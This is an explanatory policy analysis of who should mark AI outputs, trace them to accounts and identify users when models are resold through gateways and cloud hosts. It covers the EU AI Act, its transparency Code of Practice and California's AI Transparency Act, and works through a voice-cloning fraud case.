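# Who should trace AI outputs and identify users when AI is resold: model developers, resellers or application builders

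## The companies between an AI model and its user, and what each can see

AI traceability is the ability to establish that a machine made a given text, image or recording, which service it came from, and who asked for it. It is needed mostly when an output has done harm, for instance when a fraudster has used a faked voice. If one company trained the model, ran it and sold it directly to the fraudster, that company's records may be enough to establish all three. Often, however, a model reaches its user through several companies that each keep a different part of the record, and legislators then have to decide which records each company must keep.

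The company that trains a model is its developer. Developers commonly sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model. A reseller sells access to a developer's model to customers who hold their accounts with the reseller. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud host, resells models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its Bedrock service. OpenRouter resells access as a gateway, routing requests to many developers' models through a single connection. An application builder puts the model inside its own product, and the end user is the person or organisation that asks that product for an output. A platform, such as a social network or messaging service, may then carry the output to other people, although it had no part in making it. EU law sorts the same companies into "providers" and "deployers", categories that do not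 match these layers one to one.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that several intermediaries may work in sequence or side by side, and that no single actor has a complete picture. Developers know the weaknesses of their models but not how customers will use them, while the reverse is roughly true of users. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) expect this dispersal to make lawsuits longer and more expensive. They also note that product liability law offers a partial answer, since courts hold every party in the chain of commerce liable and let them sort out who pays. This works for dividing damages but not for tracing, which depends on someone having kept logs.

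### Marking, attribution and user identification

Tracing consists of three separate tasks. Marking means putting a sign in or on an output to show that a machine made it. Attribution means linking the output to the service or account that produced it. User identification means establishing which real person or organisation is behind the account.

A case from January 2024 shows that tracing an AI output to an account may not identify the person most responsible, even when no reseller is involved. Before the presidential primary in New Hampshire, voters received a robocall in which a voice like President Joe Biden's urged them to stay at home. Pindrop, an outside company that detects voice fraud, analysed the audio and put the likelihood that it came from ElevenLabs, a developer of synthetic speech, at 99%, according to PolitiFact. ElevenLabs then traced the recording to an account and suspended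 it, a person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2024). Paul Carpenter, a magician, made the recording and said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. But he had made it for a fee of $150, and the man behind the robocall was Steve Kramer, a political consultant, Ramer (2024) reported for the Associated Press. Even a perfect account record would have identified Carpenter rather than Kramer.

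A company can also do one task without the others. A developer can mark every recording with the same inaudible signal without knowing who any of the customers are. An application builder may copy every customer's passport and still send out unmarked recordings.

Model developers already commonly trace requests to a particular user without learning who that person is. OpenAI recommends that builders attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user, to their requests, and it blocks that code when it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules. It does not want to know who the person is. *Safety best practices* advises builders to hash the username or email address first, which turns it into a string from which OpenAI cannot simply read the original. Anthropic accepts a similar code and asks customers to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. A blocked person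 can come back under a new code unless the builder prevents them from opening a second account, which OpenAI asks builders to do.

### What passes between the layers in one request

Suppose someone types a sentence into a speech application whose builder buys its model from a reseller. The application's server sends the reseller a request containing the sentence, the model's name, any instructions and settings, and an API key, a secret string that identifies the builder's account with the reseller. As *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes, encryption protects each leg of the journey, but the reseller decrypts the request on arrival, chooses where to send it and forwards it over a new connection. The reseller can therefore read and change the content, and its customers usually cannot inspect what it sends on.

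The key attached to a request changes before the request reaches the developer. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that makes this change inside a financial-services company. Employees and applications present an internal credential, and the gateway obtains the vendor's credential, attributes its use to the caller and never hands it over. A commercial reseller that uses its own account with the developer does much the same for outside customers. The developer receives a request that carries the reseller's key, comes from the reseller's server and appears on the reseller's bill. The reseller therefore can't see the end user's account, and the developer can't see the end user's account or the builder's.

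The optional code for the end user can cross both handovers. OpenRouter's guide to user tracking tells builders that it folds the code into a hashed identity before sending it upstream and never forwards the original. Builders who send no code leave all their users under one account-level identity, so a block that one person triggers can affect them all. Vercel, which runs another gateway, suggests a session ID for people who have not signed in, so even a complete trail for them would end at a browser session.

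The answer travels back the same way, with the model's name and a count of tokens (the units of text customers pay for). The reseller controls those fields too. Wu and colleagues compared 20 resellers with the developers' own services. Seven of the ten that undercut the official price, and two of the ten that did not, gave measurably different answers than the developers' services did for at least one of the two models tested. These resellers may have swapped the model, but altered instructions or stored answers could have the same effect. A builder who believes a recording came from a particular developer's model may therefore be wrong, and may send an investigator to the wrong company.

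### Who holds what

The table gives the usual position. Contracts and settings can change almost any cell.

| Layer | Prompts and outputs | Account records | Payment details | Network addresses | Real name of the end user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Often for 30 days; none under zero retention, or where AWS hosts the model | Direct customers | Direct customers | The server that sent the request | Only if the end user is a direct customer |
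| Cloud host | From nothing to 30 days, depending on the model | Its own customers | Its own customers | The server that sent the request | Only if the end user is its own customer |
| Gateway | In transit; stored if the customer agrees | Its own customers, with their calls and spending | Its own customers | Its customers' staff and servers | Only if the end user is its own customer |
| Application builder | Whatever the product saves | Registered end users | Paying end users, often through a payment company | End users' devices | If the builder asks for it |
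| Platform | The posted file, without the prompt | Whoever posted it | Seldom any | The poster's device | The poster's, if the platform asks for it |

The first column sets the time limit on most traces. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses, including speech, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Google's standard period is 90 days, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use. Some customers can have shorter periods. Under a system OpenAI previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer controls the stored content, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. Anthropic has moved in the other direction, introducing a 30-day retention policy for business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention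 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

What a developer can see depends as much on the sales route as on its own policy. Under AWS's *Data retention*, a developer whose model runs on Bedrock receives neither prompts nor outputs. AWS keeps them for up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and its two successors, and its staff may review them during that time, but it does not retain them for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic may therefore never have seen a harmful output that a victim reports to it. AWS may not know who the end user is either. It holds its customers responsible for what their end users enter, and under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* it sends questions about suspected violations to the email address on the customer's account.

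Account records are limited in the same way. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) covers inputs, outputs, API calls, credits used and the network addresses of the customer's employees and contractors. The list does not include the addresses of the customer's own end customers, if it has any, and prompt logging is off by default.

Ansari finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS all tie their direct customers' requests to an authenticated account, but he distinguishes this from full "know your customer" checks, which require banks to verify who a customer is and keep the record. Anthropic requires business customers to cooperate when it asks to verify their identity and their use of the service, but this does not give it a list of those customers' users.

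### An invented case: the director's voice

In a hypothetical case, a developer of voice models has 10,000 direct accounts. One belongs to a reseller, which serves 300 applications with 2 million users in total. One of those applications, a dubbing tool, has 40,000 users. A user of the tool clones the voice of a company director and makes a recording in which the "director" orders an urgent transfer. An accounts clerk at the company hears it and sends the money. The defrauded company has only the audio file.

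The victim first has to find out that the recording was AI-generated and which developer's model made it. A mark in the recording would help if the developer added one and it survived. ElevenLabs, for example, supports C2PA, a standard for storing a file's origin in its metadata, and offers the public a classifier that estimates whether audio came from its own tools. But metadata does not survive a phone call, and a classifier for one developer's voices is of little use if the voice came from another. If the developer can't be identified, nobody will know where to ask for the records further down the chain, even if they are all intact.

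If the victim does reach the developer, the developer must find the request that produced the file. This is quick if the mark contains an account number. Otherwise the developer has to compare the recording with its logs, and if it keeps logs for 30 days and the fraud comes to light in the sixth week, they will be gone. A stored copy of the cloned voice might remain, since some services keep these longer. OpenAI, for example, keeps data from its voices endpoint until it is deleted, but the user can delete it.

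A successful search identifies the reseller's account among the developer's 10,000 accounts, but that still leaves 2 million people. If the reseller had passed on a code for each end user, the developer could narrow the search to one of them. The companies further down the chain would still have to match that code to an account.

Next, the reseller probably has a list of calls for billing, even with prompt logging off. Using the time and size of the request, it should be able to pick out the dubbing tool from its 300 customers, which leaves 40,000 possible users. This assumes that the reseller still exists, answers inquiries and keeps records. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in academic papers. Individuals without transparent identity information ran 15 of them, only one had a valid corporate registration, and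 four had shut down by the time the paper was written. With a reseller like that, the trace would probably end here, however carefully the developer and the builder had kept records.

The dubbing tool's builder looks for whoever made a recording at that moment. If users must log in, it finds an account, which contains whatever the builder asked for at sign-up. This may be only a free email address. OpenAI advises builders that asking for a credit card or an ID card reduces risk, but this is only advice. ElevenLabs restricts voice cloning to those of its own customers whose accounts are verified with billing details. However, a card can be stolen, and an account holder can be someone like Carpenter, who made a recording because another man paid for it.

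If the recording arrived through a messaging service, the police can also start from the sender's account there, which may help them more than working through the chain of companies behind the model. But the sender may not have made the recording, and the service's records do not show which model produced it.

The victim has no contract with the developer, the reseller or the builder, and each owes its own customers some confidentiality. OpenRouter's agreement, for example, treats customer data as confidential but allows disclosure without the customer's consent where the law requires it. The victim may therefore need a separate legal order for each company, and each order takes time while the logs expire. The developer is in the best position to recognise the recording but cannot name the person who made it. The builder may have the name but has no reason to look for it until someone asks.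 This leaves open which company the law should require to mark the recording, which to link it to an account, and which to know who is behind that account.

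## The view that whoever puts the product on the market should mark its outputs

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the company that offers a finished AI product under its own name to mark what the product generates. In a resale chain, that company is usually the application builder, even if it trained no model and owns no servers. European product law has long taken the same approach. For example, a company that has a toaster made and sells it under its own brand is responsible for it, whoever supplied the heating element.

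The argument for this rule starts with the application builder's control over the finished product. A company that sells a dubbing tool decides which voices its customers may copy, what the screen tells them and in which format they download the result. It may also mix the synthetic speech with music and compress the file, and either step can damage a mark that the voice model's developer added earlier. Because the developer never receives the finished file, only the builder can check that the mark is still there when the customer downloads it.

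The builder also knows what the product is for, and whether an output needs a mark depends on that. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), spelling corrections, translated text, source code and image captions need no mark, but a summary of an article does, and so does realistic speech in a particular person's voice. One model can produce all of these. Its developer would often have to guess from the requests which kind of output it was producing, while the builder of a spell-checker knows. A developer that marked everything to be safe would put an AI mark on letters that people wrote themselves and used AI only to punctuate.

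A regulator also has to find someone responsible, and the company named on the product is the easiest to find. The regulator can write to that company without knowing which reseller or developer supplies it. Companies outside the EU have the same duties if they put the product on the EU market or if people in the EU use its outputs. The Commission would exempt a foreign company whose outputs reach the EU only through incidental or unforeseeable use.

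### Who counts as a provider

Article 3(3) of the EU AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. Under Article 3(4), a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission takes "authority" to mean responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used, so a company can be a deployer without any technical control over the system. A company that develops a video generator and uses it to make its own advertisements is both a provider and a deployer.

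The Act distinguishes a system from a model. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that a model becomes part of a system when someone combines it with other components, such as a user interface. A developer that sells only API access to its model therefore has no marking duty under Article 50, but it does have one for its own chatbot. Article 50 places duties only on providers and deployers, so a reseller that just forwards requests to another company's model probably has none, unless it also sells something like a chat tool under its own brand.

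Someone who changes an existing system can become a provider too. If a company modifies another firm's generative system, for instance by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name, the Commission treats that company as the provider of the new system. The first firm stays responsible for the original. Article 25 has more detailed rules, but only for high-risk systems, a category that includes uses in recruitment, education and border control. Anyone who puts their name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties.

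A company that only rebrands somebody else's dubbing tool fits neither rule neatly, because it hasn't developed the tool or had it developed, and the tool isn't high-risk. The original builder would still have to mark the outputs, so a mark should exist, but the name customers see might not be that of the company responsible for it.

| Company or person | Role under the Act | Duty under Article 50 |
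|---|---|---|
| Developer selling access to a model | None under Article 50 | None, though the Commission encourages marking |
| Developer with its own chatbot or image tool | Provider | Mark outputs and make them detectable |
| Reseller forwarding requests | Usually neither provider nor deployer | Usually none |
| Application builder | Provider | Mark outputs and make them detectable |
| Business using the application | Deployer | Label deepfakes and some published text |
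| Private person using it for personal ends | Not a deployer | None |
| Platform carrying the output | Neither, if it only carries it | None, though the Commission encourages it to preserve marks |

### What providers and deployers must do

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and to make them detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Commission treats marking and detection as two parts of one duty, so a builder does not comply if nobody else can read its hidden signal.

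Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose, in a way people can see or hear, that a deepfake is artificial. Under the Act, a deepfake is a picture, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that looks or sounds like a real person, object, place or event, and that people would wrongly take for genuine. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. They can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people can't perceive it. Someone who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it, but the provider of the tool must still have marked the file.

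Article 53(1)(b) separately requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations under the Act. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the technical means needed to integrate the model but not marking. The developer therefore has to document its model but doesn't have to build a mark into it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes the model rules, which cover documentation and training data, as complementary to Article 50, which covers outputs.

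Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking outputs, a deadline that has now passed. It did not delay the article's other duties, and nobody has to mark content from before 2 August.

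Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a builder with a turnover of €2 million faces at most €60,000. National market surveillance authorities, which also police product rules, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles cases where one company provides both the model and the system built on it, so a developer's own app and an outside builder's app may have different regulators even if they run on the same model.

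### The guidelines on borrowed marks, file histories and creators

The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines in July 2026, just before the duties began. It explained in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption, which had to wait for the translations. The Commission has since adopted the guidelines, and the translations are on the page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November. The guidelines don't bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

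The European Commission allows a builder to rely on a mark that the model's developer adds or an outside specialist supplies, as long as it meets the standard of Article 50(2). The builder remains responsible for showing that it does. If the developer's watermark disappears whenever the builder's tool compresses the audio, the builder is in breach, not the developer.

A recital to the Act mentions methods for proving where content came from, but providers "are not required to record or keep a full provenance chain". If one company's tool generates a recording and another's edits it, the file doesn't have to carry a record of both steps.

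The Commission is more restrictive about information on the person who made the content. It reads Article 50(2) as a rule about the artificial origin of content, not its author, and concludes that companies should not process information about the creator for marking and detection. It also says they should delete any other personal data as soon as detection is finished. This affects tracing, because an account number in a mark is information about the creator if the account belongs to a person. The number of a business account, such as a reseller's, is a harder case, because the reseller is a company and did not request the content.

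Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. For AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating for someone, the Commission adds that the agent must disclose the person it acts for, because others need to know who delegated authority to it and who is accountable. Article 50(1) itself mentions only that the system is artificial, so the duty to name that person has a weaker legal basis.

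The agent makes this disclosure to whoever it is dealing with, and no authority keeps a record of it. The Commission suggests the EU's digital identity wallets as a secure way to prove an agent's identity and authorisations, but it does not require providers to verify the name, so an agent set up by a fraudster could give whatever name the fraudster typed in.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

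Article 50 doesn't specify what a good mark looks like. For guidance, most companies will use a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). Six independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, academics, civil society and governments, and published the final version on 10 June. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. In its questions and answers on the Code, the Commission emphasises that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Companies that don't sign can comply by other means, but they should expect more requests for information, and the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's point by point.

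Signatories generally add digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to audio, images, video and text in a file such as a PDF. The metadata records that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. Text outside a file, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens doesn't need a watermark. The watermark should survive common changes, including compression, cropping, pitch shifting, and playing a recording aloud and recording it again. As with everything in Article 50(2), this applies only as far as is technically feasible.

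A signatory must also provide a free detector. If it has fewer than a million monthly users and its detector is expensive to run, it may charge people who submit large volumes, but never authorities, journalists or independent researchers. Signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example by putting a publicly readable signal in each file that shows which detector to use. A company that closes down without replacing its detector must hand it to the authorities so that they can still check old content.

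The Code provides an "AI" icon or an equivalent label for deployers to use. Content with no visuals, such as an audio clip, opens with a short spoken disclaimer.

Several measures that would help with tracing are optional. The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues encourages signatories to record the name of the system, the company behind it and the time of generation, and they may add the model and its version. Signatories may also keep logs or fingerprints of outputs, but the Code expressly states that this is not a general commitment to log prompts. Chinese law, by contrast, requires a file's metadata to identify the generating service.

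Still, the Code may make it easier to find the service than these options suggest. Each signatory's detector has to show whether that signatory's system made the content, so a positive result will often identify the company even if the metadata doesn't. But if a builder uses its developer's watermark and detector, the result may identify the developer but not which of the hundreds of applications using its technology made the file.

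By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labels, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the marking section. ElevenLabs, Amazon and OpenRouter are not on the list. Their absence doesn't show that they are breaking the law, since signing is voluntary and a gateway may have no marking duty.

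### No duty to identify users

A builder can comply with Article 50(2) without knowing who its users are. The article requires the builder to mark the recording as AI-generated, but not to ask for users' names, keep account records or make people log in. A free website that anyone can use anonymously meets the standard if its outputs carry a detectable mark. Other laws may require more, such as the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and hosting services.

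The Act sets much stricter record-keeping rules for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The rules are most specific for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

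Six months is longer than the 30 days for which OpenAI, for example, normally keeps prompts and responses. But even the biometric logs identify the staff who operate the system and include no identity check on customers. The logging duties have not started. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and set a date of 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. A dubbing tool would not normally be high-risk, so neither date would apply to its builder.

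### The builder that can't mark outputs itself

Many application builders are small teams running a website on top of someone else's model. They can attach metadata to an image or a recording, or buy a tool that adds a watermark after the model has generated it. Text is harder to mark because most text watermarks work by steering the model's choice of words as it writes, which API customers usually can't control. The law may therefore hold a small builder responsible for something that only the developer can do.

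Defenders of the rule can reply that the builder may rely on the developer's marks and, under the Code, also on the developer's test results and documentation. The Act takes the cost of a solution into account, the Code promises simplified compliance for small companies, and the cap on fines is lower for them. A builder can also choose its supplier. If many builders prefer developers that mark their outputs, other developers have a commercial reason to mark theirs.

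This reply depends on developers being willing to mark at the level of the model, which the European Commission only encourages. While the guidelines were still in draft, an article on the legal news site Conventus Law warned that a voluntary approach leaves builders dependent on developers that have not signed the Code. An earlier draft of the Code had made marking by the developer an obligation for signatories. The final Code commits signatories such as OpenAI and Google to marking the outputs of their own products, but it only encourages developers to put a watermark in the model for other companies to use.

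A small builder can't use its size as an excuse either, because in the Commission's view technical feasibility does not depend on an individual provider's resources. A builder that relies on a developer's mark must still show that the solution works, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out. The builder's best defence is that feasibility does depend on the technical architecture, and that it cannot watermark text from a model whose word choices it doesn't control. Nobody has yet tested that defence in court. The reply to the objection is convincing for sound and images, where a builder can add a watermark afterwards, but weak for text unless developers have a matching duty.

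A reseller may also swap the model without telling the builder, as some of those in Wu and colleagues' tests may have done. A builder that relies on one developer's watermark might then send out files with another developer's mark or none. If the developer offers a detector, the builder can protect itself fairly cheaply by running a sample of its outputs through it every day, which would also give it evidence to show a regulator.

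### The director's voice under these rules

In the invented case, the builder of the dubbing tool is the provider. Translated text needs no mark, but a recording that imitates a particular person's voice does, so the builder must mark it. The reseller and the developer have no duty under Article 50. The developer may not owe the builder documentation under Article 53(1)(b) either, because a model that only produces speech may be too narrow to count as general-purpose.

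The user may also have a duty to label the recording. The Commission counts any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional, so a habitual fraudster is a deployer and should disclose at the start of the recording that the director's voice is artificial. Someone who commits such a fraud once might fall under the exemption for personal use. Neither is likely to add a label, so the builder's hidden mark would probably be the only one on the recording.

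That mark does not help the accounts clerk, who cannot hear it and has no reason to run a detector while the "director" is demanding an urgent transfer. The Commission accepts this limit, and for hidden marks it treats "first exposure" as the moment when someone wants to check the content and uses a detector.

Once the money has gone, the company has an audio file whose metadata will not have survived the phone call, though the watermark might have. Until detectors work together, the company may have to try them one after another. If the builder used its own watermark, a positive result identifies the dubbing tool, so the company doesn't need to search the developer's 10,000 accounts or the reseller's 300 customers, and it doesn't matter whether the reseller still exists. If the builder signed the Code, the company can also download a digitally signed copy of the result to give to the police.

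If the builder used the developer's watermark instead, as the Commission allows, the same test may lead only to the developer. Investigators then have to work down through the reseller, whose records have gaps. The cheaper option can therefore make the builder's product harder to find.

If the dubbing tool was on the market before 2 August 2026, its builder did not have to mark anything until 2 December, so a recording from November could lawfully carry no mark. If the recording was made after that and has no mark, the company can complain to a market surveillance authority, which can investigate and fine the builder. But neither the complaint nor the fine would give the company the name of the person who made the recording, because the tool has 40,000 users and Article 50 does not require the builder to know who they are or to keep a record of what they made.

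## The view that the model developer should carry the duty

An application builder that relies on the model developer's watermark is responsible for a mark it did not design and cannot fix. Some would instead require the developer to mark everything its model produces, no matter who sells the finished product.

The simplest argument for this rule is that there are few developers and many builders. In the invented case, one reseller serves 300 applications. Suppose a robust watermark takes one engineer a year to build and test. If the developer does the work, all 300 applications get the watermark, and a regulator has one company to inspect. If each builder does it separately, the work takes 300 engineers, and a fraud victim may have to try hundreds of detectors.

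Developers are also in a better technical position. A developer that hosts its own model processes every request and can mark outputs as the model generates them, as most text watermarks require. When researchers find a way to strip the watermark, the developer can repair it for every product at once, whereas builders would have to update one by one and some never would. The developer may also notice misuse spread across applications. If a fraudster tries the same cloned voice in five applications, each builder sees one ordinary customer, while the developer handles all five requests.

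The developer loses this last advantage when AWS runs its model on Bedrock, because the developer then sees no requests. It can still build a watermark into the model, but only AWS can match an output to the request that produced it.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economic form of the argument comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The aim is to keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions low, which may mean charging someone who did nothing wrong. If it is unclear who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should fall on the party that can most easily pay or persuade others to take precautions. *The law and economics of AI liability* (2023), by Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, applies the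 same kind of cost analysis to AI.

The result of Calabresi's test depends on the part of tracing. The developer is clearly the cheapest avoider for marking text. Its advantage is smaller for sound and images, because a builder can add and check a watermark itself. The builder has the advantage in identifying users. The dubbing tool already has a sign-up page, while the developer would have to contact 2 million people who may never have heard of it.

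The fallback rule for unclear cases also supports giving the duty to the developer. The developer writes the terms on which its customers buy access, so it can require all of them to preserve its marks on outputs. A small application builder, such as a two-person company making a dubbing tool, can't impose terms on OpenAI.

Reinier Kraakman, another American legal scholar, developed the idea of gatekeeper liability in an article called *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper is someone who does not commit the wrong but can stop it by refusing to cooperate, as an auditor can by declining to sign false accounts. Kraakman set four conditions for making gatekeepers liable:

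- Penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter them enough.
- The gatekeeper lacks sufficient reasons of its own to intervene.
- The gatekeeper can stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for an alternative.
- The law can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Voice fraud meets the first condition, because the fraudster is hard to find. The second is debatable, since developers already suspend some abusive accounts, as ElevenLabs did after the New Hampshire robocall. The argument is weakest on the third, because a fraudster whom one developer turns away can try another, or download a model and run it at home.

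Writers on AI governance have applied the gatekeeper idea to more than one layer. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that companies renting out computing power could keep records and verify their customers on a regulator's behalf. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes that proposal alongside one in which AI companies check the users of models with dangerous capabilities, for example in synthetic biology. Under the second proposal, an AI company might ask for an ID and the intended use, watch for suspicious patterns and report them to the police. BlueDot Impact also lists drawbacks, including the privacy harm of tying a person's name to conversations that may be intimate. Gatekeeper arguments therefore support a duty on any company that can see a request and refuse it, not only the developer.

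### How the duty dropped out of the EU's Code of Practice

The EU came close to adopting this view in its voluntary Code. Under the first draft from Bontcheva and colleagues, published in December 2025, signatories that provide models were expected to have a marking technique in place before putting a model on the market. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out at the time that the AI Act's own marking duty concerns systems rather than models. Signatories that released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were to encode a mark during training in the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

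Developers' duty to mark at the level of the model lasted about three months. The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (March 2026) only "encouraged" them to do so. Conventus Law later published an analysis that attributed a binding version to Measure 1.4 of this draft, but that measure deals with optional visible labels. The final Code kept the draft's softer wording.

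The chairs explained in the second draft's introduction that they had made the parts of the first draft that went beyond the AI Act voluntary. The drafters had little basis for imposing a duty on companies that Article 50(2) doesn't cover. Their decision was about legal scope, so it is weak evidence against marking by developers. The second draft says that developers play an important role in the chain, and Slaughter and May (2026) saw the recommendations kept in the final Code as a sign of how central developers are. The EU would have to amend the Act to restore the duty.

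The change moved work down the supply chain. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) explained that builders could no longer assume that the models they buy would come with a watermark, although their contracts might require one. The second draft did give developers that wanted to sell to signatories an indirect incentive to sign, because a signatory could use another company's marking technique only if that company had also joined the marking section and shown the authorities that its technique complied. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) asked the drafters in April for stronger requirements on open-weight models, but the final text still only encourages marking in the model.

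### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act comes closest, among laws in force, to placing the duty on developers. The state passed it in 2024 as SB 942, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added duties for large online platforms, websites that host models for download, and makers of cameras and recorders. The Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. On 30 September, a further amendment, SB 1000, rewrote much of it with immediate effect, so earlier descriptions of the Act are out of date on several points, including the duties towards licensees.

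| | SB 942 as passed in 2024 | In force since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Producers of systems with over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Producers of any size |
| Visible label | Offer users the option | No requirement |
| Hidden disclosure | Provider's name, system and version, time, unique identifier | The same, plus whether the system created or altered the content |
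| Public checking tool | Free tool | Free tool, or a link to a suitable outside one |
| Licensees | Bind them by contract to keep the marking function | Notify them of their obligations |
| Licensee known to have broken the marking function | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Terminate the licence or give notice within 72 hours |

The Act applies to a "covered provider", which the text published by CalMatters (2026) defines as anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. Unlike EU law, the Act does not distinguish a model from the system built on it. It defines a generative system by its ability to produce content resembling its training data, which describes a developer's model better than a builder's website. But a builder also codes a product that generates content, so the developer and the builder may both be covered providers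 for the same recording.

The hidden disclosure is compulsory for images, video and audio, as far as technically feasible. It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and compatible with the provider's free tool, which anyone can use to check a file. Cropping, resizing and a few other minor changes do not trigger the duty. This mark is more useful for tracing than the EU's because it must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, and the time, which the Code leaves optional. The unique identifier could help further, but the Act does not say what it has to identify or require the provider to keep a record linking it to a request.

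The Act's disclosure duty does not cover text, which weakens the Act as a model for this view because text is where builders most need the developer's help. The European and Californian rules differ on text and on which company is responsible, although the chairs who wrote the EU Code's marking section called the European rules "aligned with" the Californian ones in the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

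Under the California Legislature's original *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a provider had to require its licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to mark content, and had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee had disabled it. SB 1000 replaced this with a series of notices, which Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes. The provider tells each licensee about its obligations when it grants the licence. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to terminate the licence or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If no report arrives, or the licensee reports that it did neither, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General.

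A breach that the provider knows about can therefore continue for a week before that last step, for which the Act sets no deadline. The provider has no duty to monitor or investigate its licensees, so it has nothing to report if it never learns of a breach. It is also unclear how far these rules apply to API customers. The Act refers to a licensee that modifies the *system*, but a dubbing tool that damages the watermark while compressing a recording has modified only the output. A separate ban on deleting digital watermarks may help. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists it among the laws signed that day.

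The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a month of non-compliance could cost $150,000. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue. Fraud victims cannot sue, according to The Build (2026), a technical blog that analysed the bill in August.

The Build estimated that the Act originally covered perhaps a dozen companies, all of which had compliance departments. SB 1000 removed the threshold of 1 million users, so the Act can now apply to a student who publishes a modified image model. The argument that developers are few therefore no longer fits the developers the Act covers.

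### What developers already ask of their customers

Developers have introduced identity checks without any law requiring them. OpenAI announced in 2025 that organisations would have to verify their identity before using its latest models through the API. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the market research firm Forrester expected that someone would have to show a government photo ID from a permitted country and prove that they belong to the organisation. Forrester suggested several motives, including keeping out customers from hostile countries, preventing the theft of OpenAI's technology and linking real people to harmful requests that get past the model's safeguards. These are an analyst's guesses, and only the last has much to do with tracing. A check designed mainly to protect the developer's technology may not collect what an investigator needs.

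No law requires Anthropic's checks on business customers or the end-user codes that both companies accept, and builders can leave the codes out.

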